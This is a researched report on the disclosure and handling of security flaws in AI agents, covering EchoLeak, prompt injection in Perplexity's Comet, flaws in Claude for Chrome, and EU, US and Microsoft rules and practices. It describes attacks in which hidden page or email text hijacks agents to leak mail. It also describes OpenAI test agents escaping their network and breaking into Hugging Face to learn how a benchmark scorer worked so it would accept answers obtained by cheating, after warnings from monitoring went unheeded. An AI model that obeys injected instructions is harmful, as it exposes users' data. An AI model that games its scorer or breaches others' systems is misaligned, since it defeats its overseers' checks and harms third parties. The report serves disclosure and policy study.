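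Researchers at Aim Security had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to look for such a flaw, according to Fortune (2025). They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Accounts of the repair differ slightly. The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April and new problems appeared in May, while TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that a fix was ready by April but Microsoft delayed it after finding further flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim waited until Microsoft had removed the risks before publishing its findings on 11 June.

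Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, thought nearly five months was a very long time for such a fix. TechSpot attributes the delay partly to Microsoft first trying to block the attack's routes in each affected app. This didn't work because the model behaved unpredictably and there were too many possible routes.

Microsoft accepted the report, thanked Aim and rated the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3. It fixed the flaw on its own servers and assigned a CVE number. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record, shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published it on 11 June. The record doesn't list an affected version because customers of an online service don't choose which version they use.

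Microsoft has continued this practice. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another flaw that the company had already fixed, and gives its purpose as "to provide further transparency". Microsoft used the same wording for a third Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824. All three flaws allowed information to leak, so fixing EchoLeak did not end the problem in Copilot. This fits Aim's argument that EchoLeak came from a basic weakness in agent design.

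Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft holds most of the relevant records. A customer's security team can use a CVE entry to ask informed questions, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone read the customer's email before the fix.

### Perplexity's Comet browser

Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025 and advertised "enterprise-grade security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*. The company had paid Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to attack the product in April. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques that could steal a user's Gmail messages when the user asked Comet to summarise a malicious page. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had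 helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity has also published a blog post and a research paper on how it deals with prompt injection.

Brave, which makes a competing browser, found another attack that July. It also began when a user asked for a summary of a page containing hidden instructions, and it could end with the attacker taking over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, give these dates:

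- **25 July 2025:** Brave reported the flaw.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave tested the fix and found it incomplete.
- **13 August:** Brave tested again, and the flaw appeared to be fixed.
- **20 August:** Brave published its report. It later added that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

Brave's last two results are compatible if Perplexity had stopped the attack Brave demonstrated but not similar ones. This could also explain how Perplexity closed the gaps from the April audit but still released a browser that Brave could attack in July. The result of a single test can depend on small details of the attack. When Trail of Bits corrected some accidental spelling mistakes in one of its attacks, the attack stopped working. A developer who had tested only the corrected version might have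 concluded that the browser was safe.

Brave's timeline records each retest as a pass or a fail. The attack's success rate across many variations, before and after the fix, would have shown how much Perplexity had improved the product and how much risk remained.

Brave reported on 1 October that Comet would also follow instructions hidden in screenshots, gave notice of publication the next day and published on 21 October (Chaikin and Sahib, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*). Chaikin and Sahib record no reply or fix from Perplexity. Willison wrote on 21 October that Brave's post left unclear whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw, or whether the maker of Fellou, another browser, had fixed a similar one.

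Brave gave Perplexity 26 days before publishing the first report and 20 days before the second, much less than the customary 90. It gave Fellou 62 days, and it withheld details of a flaw in another browser, Opera Neon, at Opera's request. Early publication warned Comet's users that summarising a page could expose their accounts. But three or four weeks is very little time to fix a whole class of attacks, given that Microsoft needed months to fix EchoLeak.

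### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's agent work in a browser where the user is logged in to various accounts. By default, the agent asks before acting, but users can choose "Act without asking".

In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that the extension didn't check whether a click came from a person. Another extension with access to claude.ai could imitate a click and start one of nine built-in tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

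According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker couldn't write new instructions for Claude, and in the default mode the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. The fake click therefore requested a task, but it replaced the user's approval only if the user had already chosen "Act without asking". Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

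Manifold also found that a setting in the URL of the extension's side panel could start Claude with all permission checks turned off. Only the extension could create that URL, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this one.

The problem with clicks followed from an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which LayerX found in April. The extension had trusted any code running on claude.ai, and LayerX showed that another extension could therefore give Claude any instruction and bypass its confirmation steps. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to the nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports the researchers' criticism that the fix limited the requests outsiders could make without restricting who could make them.

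Manifold sent both findings to Anthropic's bug bounty on 21 May, according to TechRadar. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both. It closed the report about clicks because the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other as informative, arguing that the extension used that setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

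Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. Manifold then checked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found the relevant code unchanged from the version it had first tested. The Hacker News examined that release itself and confirmed both findings. As of 14 July, it had found no patch, CVE, advisory or public response from Anthropic.

Anthropic's answer on the second finding is defensible because nobody had shown how an attacker could use the setting. Its handling of the first is harder to defend. Vendors often merge duplicate reports, but the second reporter then depends on the original report staying open until the fix is ready. Once Anthropic marked the original report as resolved, nobody outside the company could tell whether a fix was coming or Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

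The attack worked only if the user had installed another extension that was malicious or compromised. The approval box gave users in the default mode some protection, although testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A request to run one of Claude's built-in tasks would probably look even less suspicious than those commands.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

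OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during an internal test. The incident shows how both companies told the public about harm that agents had already caused. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles flaws in a product, because no customer was using the agents.

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which they could do without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company had not identified the attacker or the model.

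OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI reported this to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI was using to measure their hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with refusals reduced for the test. They had first reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, a program that fetches software for isolated computers.

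This statement identified the attacker but left out much of what other companies would need to learn from the case. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of its founders, had called for a fuller account. OpenAI had not yet explained how the two models worked together or how its internal controls had failed.

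More information came out over the next five weeks:

- **27 July:** Hugging Face published a technical timeline that reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.
- **28 July:** OpenAI named the package proxy as Artifactory, made by the company JFrog, and disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on other services. Willison noted that JFrog's release notes listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI.
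- **5 August:** OpenAI described the incident at the Black Hat security conference. The talk revealed how it had learned that its own agents were responsible, as Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

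The August reports corrected the explanation of why the agents attacked. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the test's answers before they broke into Hugging Face. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to get around. A company that had read only the July statement might have concluded that hiding a test's answers was enough to remove the motive for such an attack.

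The technical report also gave new evidence of how well OpenAI had monitored its agents. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July, but the report described several earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A service failure in early July then revealed that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

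OpenAI and Hugging Face both revised their accounts of the incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face softened a claim about the answer key, and argues that such changes are a failure only if a company makes them silently. Dated corrections let readers see what each company knew at the time. They also make it easier for a company to publish before every detail is certain.

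Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes largely from OpenAI itself, although a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes.

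The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers in July to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until it was independently corroborated, because the story advertised the models' capabilities. The main events are now well corroborated. Hugging Face had recorded the intrusion before it knew OpenAI was involved, and METR and Redwood studied about 1,300 agent transcripts.

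The CVEs cover only the flaws in Artifactory, which JFrog could patch, so an incident report had to disclose the agents' willingness to attack another company to pass a test.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Report to publication | Developer's answer | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Report date not given; published February 2026 | Outside the threat model | None recorded | None cited |
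| EchoLeak | About five months | Accepted and rated critical | Yes, on Microsoft's servers | Yes |
| Comet, first Brave report | 26 days | Acknowledged within two days | Incomplete, according to Brave | None cited |
| Comet, second Brave report | 20 days | None recorded | None recorded | None cited |
| Claude for Chrome | About seven weeks | Closed both reports | None by 14 July 2026 | None by 14 July 2026 |
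| Hugging Face incident | Five days between the two companies' first statements | OpenAI accepted responsibility | Artifactory patched; OpenAI changed its controls | Yes, for Artifactory |

EchoLeak and the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions both let an outsider's text turn an agent into a confused deputy. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a critical flaw, whereas Anthropic considered the flaw in its extensions to be the user's risk.

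The difference may come from what each company had promised. Microsoft sold Copilot as a service with its own permission system, so a leak broke that promise. Anthropic described its MCP integration as a tool for running whatever the user chose to install. Microsoft could also repair EchoLeak without removing a feature that customers had deliberately turned on. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that customers should ask, before connecting tools, whether the vendor considers the combination its responsibility.

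### Why these cases are not typical

People tend to hear about a flaw report when its handling has gone wrong. If a vendor fixes a flaw in a week and thanks the researcher, there may be little to write about. A vendor's refusal to fix a flaw gives the researcher more to write about, and often a reason to publish at once, because there is no fix to wait for.

Selective publication can make disputes look much more common than they are. In a made-up example, vendors receive 1,000 reports about agents, settle 900 amicably and dispute 100. If researchers publish 5% of the settled cases and 60% of the disputes, the public sees 45 settled cases and 60 disputes. Disputes would make up 57% of the published cases but only 10% of all reports.

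Developers sometimes fix flaws quietly. The SANS Internet Storm Center mentions a flaw in ChatGPT that could leak data from the environment where it runs code. The security company Check Point reported it privately, OpenAI fixed it on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it. Other cases may never become public. Three vendors paid for the reports about leaked GitHub credentials but published no advisories, so customers would have heard nothing if the researcher had also kept quiet.

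The finders' commercial interests also affect which cases appear. LayerX sells browser security, and Aim studied Copilot partly to develop guardrails against such attacks. Brave was building its own browser agent while it tested Comet, and said so in its first report. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's work shaped the debate about these products and influenced how other companies released theirs; such attention is valuable to a competitor.

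These interests don't make the findings false. The Hacker News could confirm Manifold's claims by examining the extension. Commercial interests are more likely to influence which products researchers test, how severely they score a flaw and what headline they choose. LayerX's score of 10 out of 10 deserves more caution than Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak, because Microsoft was rating its own product and had no commercial reason to exaggerate the severity.

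Paid audits have the opposite bias. Trail of Bits published its work on Comet ten months after the audit, with a favourable comment from the client. A company that disliked an audit's results might not allow publication.

News coverage can also make separate findings look like a sudden wave. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) grouped the report of the Claude for Chrome flaw with three other studies that appeared within about ten days in July 2026. These publications are evidence of active research, but the flaws may have existed for months, and the number of attacks may not have changed.

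Two of the product cases here involve Anthropic. It may refuse more reports than other vendors, have more products that researchers want to test, or put more code on users' computers, where researchers can examine it. To compare vendors fairly, outsiders would need to know how many reports each received, how many it accepted and how long the fixes took.

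## Legal duties and official guidance

As of December 2026, several laws require developers to assess risks, report certain attacks or tell users about them. None of the laws described here requires vendors to publish how many flaw reports they reject or how long their fixes take. The legal texts are good evidence of what a company must do, but not of whether it complies, and legislators wrote most of them with other products or dangers in mind.

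### Which agent products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to a general security law for agent products. It applies to "products with digital elements" that a company supplies commercially in the EU, even free of charge. These include software and hardware, along with any remote data processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, provided the manufacturer developed that processing or is responsible for it.

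The European Commission published guidance on these terms on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects national authorities to look to it. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, including phone apps and browser extensions. It doesn't cover a web application that people reach only through a browser, unless the application supports the functions of a covered product.

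On this reading, the Act applies to Claude Code, the Atlas browser and the Claude for Chrome extension. It would also apply to the mail agent and the developer's servers behind it if the agent came as an app, but if the agent existed only as a website, neither the site nor the servers would be covered, even if the servers did the same work. Medium-sized and larger cloud companies have separate network and system security duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive.

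A model that another company runs probably isn't legally part of the product, because the agent's developer neither designed it nor controls it. The developer would still have to account for the model's weaknesses when assessing its own product.

Browsers and operating systems belong to a class of "important" products. An outside body must assess these products unless the manufacturer fully applies recognised standards or holds a suitable certificate. Atlas and Comet would fall into this class, but containing a browser would not by itself put the mail agent in it. The manufacturer's duties do not apply to an open-source agent that nobody monetises, although an organisation that supports its development may have lighter duties.

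Calling an agent a "preview" gives a company only limited legal relief. The company may release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for testing, for no longer than the testing requires, and with a visible notice. A preview that people use for real work for two years would be hard to defend under those conditions.

### The required risk assessment

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks before selling it and keep the assessment up to date while it supports the product. The assessment must cover the product's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable use, operating environment and the assets to protect, so it will contain much of what engineers put in a threat model.

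Products already on the market are exempt from these requirements until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an update can count as a substantial modification if it changes data flows or adds outside connections in a way not foreseen in the original assessment. Agents often gain new connections, and an update that linked the mail agent to payroll systems might qualify.

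The Act also limits how much residual risk a developer may accept. The product's security must be appropriate to its risks, and the Commission's guidance warns that the level required may differ from what the company's own risk tolerance would suggest.

The Act's requirement that products, where applicable, reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" is a poor fit for agents. The definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit. This seems to cover prompt injection, which developers admit they can't eliminate, so a strict reading would keep most agents off the European market. A developer could reply that the requirement depends on the risk assessment, and that enforced limits can make the weakness impractical to exploit. Authorities will have to decide which reading applies.

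### Reporting attacks and incidents

The reporting duties started early, on 11 September 2026, and apply even to products sold before that date. Manufacturers report through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Each report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

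A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it learns of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available

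If a criminal's email made the mail agent forward tax documents, the developer would probably have to report it. The developer would not have to report a researcher's demonstration, such as LayerX's calendar attack, because no malicious actor was involved, but could still do so voluntarily.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, with the same first two deadlines and a final report one month after the 72-hour notification. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, which implies that accidents can count. An agent disabling its own security controls to finish a task could therefore qualify.

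The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of a problem, which makes them weaker for agents because hijackings are hard to notice. A developer with poor monitoring will have less to report than one with good monitoring.

The flaw may also be in someone else's component. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer must report such a flaw to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Either way, the manufacturer must normally tell the component's maintainer about the flaw.

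The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, how they can protect themselves. If it delays, the CSIRT may tell them instead. A CSIRT may also inform the public about an incident, or order the manufacturer to do so, if this would limit the harm or otherwise serve the public interest.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy, which many AI vendors lacked when Piao and colleagues surveyed them. Once a security update is available, they must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and its effects, though they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This should make unannounced fixes to installed tools, like those for the leaked GitHub credentials, much harder to justify. A repair on the vendor's own servers may not count as a "security update".

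Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article on fines isn't among the provisions that took effect early, so it appears that no fines can be imposed until December 2027.

### Does the Act require public threat models?

Kohnfelder and Shostack want companies to publish their threat models, and write that the Act is "tantamount to requiring" this from late 2027. They reason that manufacturers must include the risk assessment in the technical documentation, and that a threat model is an essential part of that assessment.

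The public has no general right to see the technical documentation. Manufacturers must keep it available to market surveillance authorities for at least ten years and hand it over on a reasoned request. If the product needs an outside assessor, the assessor sees it too. Those who receive it must protect trade secrets, and the assessor may release its own report only with the manufacturer's agreement.

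The one exception is that the maker of an open-source product in the "important" class may avoid an outside assessment by publishing the technical documentation. An open-source agent browser could take this route, and its users could then read the risk assessment.

Other customers will receive a separate document, the information for users. It must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, including foreseeable misuse. Kohnfelder and Shostack quote this rule to support their claim, and it does give the claim some support. The mail agent's developer might have to warn users about letting the agent read strangers' mail and send messages without approval. But the Act defines a significant risk partly by a high likelihood of an incident, and nobody has published good figures on how often criminals attack mail agents, so a developer could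 argue that the likelihood is low and leave the warning out.

Businesses that build a component into their own products get somewhat more information, because its manufacturer must supply what they need to comply with the Act. Buyers can also demand a threat model by contract. Kohnfelder and Shostack cite Australian guidance under which buyers of industrial equipment should require a "full and detailed" one. The Act makes it more likely that a threat model exists when a buyer asks for one, which helps buyers but falls well short of publication.

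### Frontier-model laws and data protection

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a start-up that builds a mail agent on a licensed model has no duties under it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

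Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
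- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The theft of a tax return would fit none of these. A worm that emptied bank accounts through millions of mail agents might meet the second. The intrusion at Hugging Face comes closest to the fourth, but would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and their conduct showed the required increase in risk.

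The EU's AI Act has two sets of incident-reporting duties. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants but not ordinary mail agents, will have to report them to national authorities, usually within 15 days. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

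Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Most hijackings cause none of the physical harms, but a large theft of private mail might fall into the last category, because privacy is a fundamental right in the EU. Even then, the duty would fall on the model's provider, not on a separate company that built the agent.

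The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much more likely to apply to stolen mail. The organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data must report a breach to a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. That organisation may be the agent's developer or the business that uses the agent, depending on the product. A breach includes accidental disclosure, so an agent that sends a customer's file to the wrong person can trigger the reporting duty without any attack.

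### Security claims and the US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no close equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act for software in general, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Zoom, for example, settled with the FTC after the agency alleged in 2020 that the company had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings.

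The same reasoning could apply to an agent. Suppose the mail agent's developer advertised that it "never sends anything without your approval", but knew that a planted email could get around the approval prompt. A warning on a help page might not be enough to correct the claim. Kohnfelder and Shostack remark that if a one-line threat model declared all discovered threats fully mitigated, an "activist FTC" could even treat it as a promise that the product has no security issues.

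This gives developers a reason to describe residual risk accurately, but also to make fewer specific promises, since a vague claim is harder to disprove.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. The reported topics could include agent products, but they don't show that the FTC is examining prompt injection or any particular security claim.

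### Guidance from CISA, its partners and NIST

Official guidance gives far more technical detail than these laws, but it is voluntary. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies.

The agencies ask developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, set explicit limits on what it can plan, and let people interrupt its work and reverse its actions. Developers should base their tests on threat models and repeat the tests with different tools and levels of autonomy. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and developers should be able to roll an agent back to a version known to behave well.

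The agencies advise organisations that buy agents to do their own threat modelling before connecting one to their systems. Buyers should also expand access in stages, rehearse their response to a compromised agent, and decide in advance who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Agents should not be able to write to logs, so that a hijacked one can't erase the evidence.

The broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the mail agent, since almost every mailbox contains something sensitive. The caution is justified, but a company that has already decided to let an agent read its mail will find the detailed controls more useful.

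NIST's work on agents is also voluntary for private companies. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. These would help an organisation choose controls for the agents it uses. The 2026 request for information was aimed more at developers and researchers. A large company can make either body's advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, but someone who downloads a mail agent at home can't.

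### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: risk assessment | Sale of a covered product from 11 December 2027 | Before sale, then kept up to date | Authorities on request; an outside assessor if required | No, except for some open-source products |
| Cyber Resilience Act: information for users | Sale of a covered product from 11 December 2027 | With the product | Users | Users do |
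| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability | Awareness of malicious exploitation | 24 hours; 72 hours; 14 days after a corrective measure | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users | Not automatically |
| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Awareness of the incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the second notice | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users | If the authorities decide so |
| Cyber Resilience Act: fixed vulnerability | Release of a security update, from 11 December 2027 | On release, with delay allowed for patching | The public | Yes |
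| SB 53: risk summary | Release of a new frontier model by a large developer | By release | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Only in anonymised yearly summaries |
| AI Act: most capable models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not automatically |
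| AI Act: high-risk systems | Serious incident, from December 2027 at the earliest | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National authorities | Not automatically |
| GDPR: personal data breach | Awareness of a breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours; without undue delay for people at high risk | Data protection authority; people at high risk | Not automatically |
| FTC Act: no deceptive claims | A misleading statement or omission that matters to consumers | None; applies at all times | No report required | If the FTC brings a public case |

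## How the review of agent features compares with earlier software launches

Most of the laws above leave the developer to decide whether a product is secure enough to release. Software companies had methods for making that decision long before agents existed, and Microsoft has described its own in detail. Its documents are good evidence of what it told its engineers to do, but weaker evidence of what they did, because most of the reviews stayed inside the company.

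### From STRIDE to a final security review

The STRIDE categories come from *The threats to our products*, a paper that Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote for their colleagues. They asked every product team to work through the six categories while designing a product, and to look for flaws in the code afterwards.

*The Threats to Our Products*, the Microsoft paper that introduced STRIDE, didn't require teams to stop every attack. Some denial-of-service attacks are so hard to prevent that the paper allowed teams to leave them unaddressed, as long as they identified each one and justified the decision. It required the same explanation for threats that software alone can't stop, such as a dishonest administrator. Written exclusions are therefore as old as STRIDE, but customers couldn't read them. Even the paper appeared only in an internal journal, and according to Shostack's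 *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public couldn't get it for more than a decade. Loren Kohnfelder, who co-wrote the paper, and Shostack now argue that companies should publish their threat models.

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all full-time Microsoft staff a memo called "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted in full. He wrote that when adding a feature conflicts with fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security." According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, a lecture slide that cites the New York Times, 7,000 programmers stopped development that February for security training.

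The reviews of early 2002 grew into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Howard, in *How Do They Do It?*, gives it two goals: fewer security defects, and less severe ones among those that remain. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe six phases:

1. **Requirements.** A central security team assigns the product an adviser, who stays with it until release.
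2. **Design.** The product team lists the features that attackers could reach and builds a threat model for each component. It can also set extra conditions for release, such as a period in which outsiders report no new flaws that affect the product.
3. **Implementation.** Programmers follow coding standards, review one another's code and run tools that scan it for errors. They also use fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it fails.
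4. **Verification.** While outside users try a beta version, the team does another round of code review and security testing, which includes old code carried over from earlier versions.
5. **Release.** The central team carries out a Final Security Review, two to six months before the software is finished.
6. **Support.** Staff investigate reported flaws and look for the mistakes that caused them.

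By 2005 Microsoft was making the process mandatory for software that handled personal information, that organisations would use, or that connected to a network. The mail agent meets all three conditions. Howard told eWeek that the rule covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

The Final Security Review was internal to Microsoft but independent of the product team. Its purpose was to give senior managers an estimate of how well the product would withstand attack, rather than a simple pass or fail. It could still lead to changes in a product, and Lipner and Howard credit it with a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

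Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft built using its new security process, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000, which was built without it. The newer version's web server needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard, who both worked on security at Microsoft, found these results encouraging but thought the samples were too small for firm conclusions. Comparing two versions also can't separate the effect of the process from everything else that changed between them.

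### Excluding attacks is an old practice

Once a product is on sale, its maker has to decide which reported flaws deserve a security update. Microsoft calls its severity threshold for this the "bug bar". It published the Windows version in September 2018, along with the wider criteria it uses to judge reports (BetaNews, *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, 2018). It had shown researchers a draft that June so they would know in advance which kinds of flaw it intended to fix (Microsoft, 2018).

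Under the criteria, Microsoft asks whether a flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to fix before the next version of Windows. If either answer is no, Microsoft normally considers a fix only for that next version.

A boundary separates parts of the system with different levels of trust. For example, one user shouldn't be able to read another's files without permission, and a website shouldn't be able to reach outside the browser's sandbox. Microsoft intends to fix serious flaws in these boundaries. It makes no such commitment for "defence in depth" protections, which make attacks harder but have known limits.

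User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change, belongs to the second group. Someone who finds a way around it can't expect Microsoft to issue a security update for that alone. Microsoft had therefore decided, years before it shipped agents, that the prompt was useful but not a boundary it would guarantee.

The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, also excludes attackers who have logged in to a computer as its user, or whose software already runs with that user's privileges. Such an attacker could read the user's files or alter Chrome itself, and no application could reliably defend against that. Microsoft's Edge team also rejects bounty claims for local attacks, as *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains.

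### Is excluding prompt injection the same?

OpenClaw's maintainers exclude prompt injection unless the attack gets past another control, and Anthropic placed LayerX's calendar attack on Claude Desktop Extensions outside its threat model. Both could cite the precedents above, but Chrome excludes local attackers because they already control the computer. That reason doesn't apply here, because a stranger who emails a mail agent controls nothing until the agent follows the email's instructions.

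Defence-in-depth features are a closer comparison. Microsoft reasons that bypassing one poses no direct risk, because the attacker must still break a security boundary or find another way in, such as deceiving the user. The same reasoning works for an agent in a sandbox with no private data and no way to send messages. A successful injection there gains the attacker very little, so a developer can sensibly decline to treat every injection as a flaw. But the mail agent can read a whole mailbox and send messages. If it has no enforced limit on recipients or attachments, the attacker has no further boundary to break, and a policy that excludes injections also excludes the theft of the mail.

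When an agent follows a malicious email, the fault lies with the product, whose developer chose the model, and not with the user. A developer might disagree, arguing that this is the same kind of mistake as a user being tricked into running a malicious program, which Microsoft has never promised Windows would protect against. When someone reports a misleading display in Chrome, Chromium's developers ask whether it would deceive a "reasonable and prudent" user, but there is no agreed standard for how prudent an agent should be.

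Chromium's rules for AI features, like Google's bounty rules, depend mostly on the result of an attack. Its developers don't count it as a vulnerability if a user pastes in a malicious prompt or if hidden text on a page changes an answer, since they can't always detect hidden text. But if a page makes an AI feature leak information or take an action the user didn't intend, they ask for a report and say they may treat it as a security issue.

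One of Chromium's exclusions is harder to defend. Its developers don't accept reports that a page got an AI feature to create a link that would leak information if the user followed it, on the grounds that web pages can already show people links. But an ordinary page can't read the user's mailbox, and an assistant that has read it could put some of its contents into the link. Chrome requires the user to act before it follows such a link, which helps only if the user can recognise the danger.

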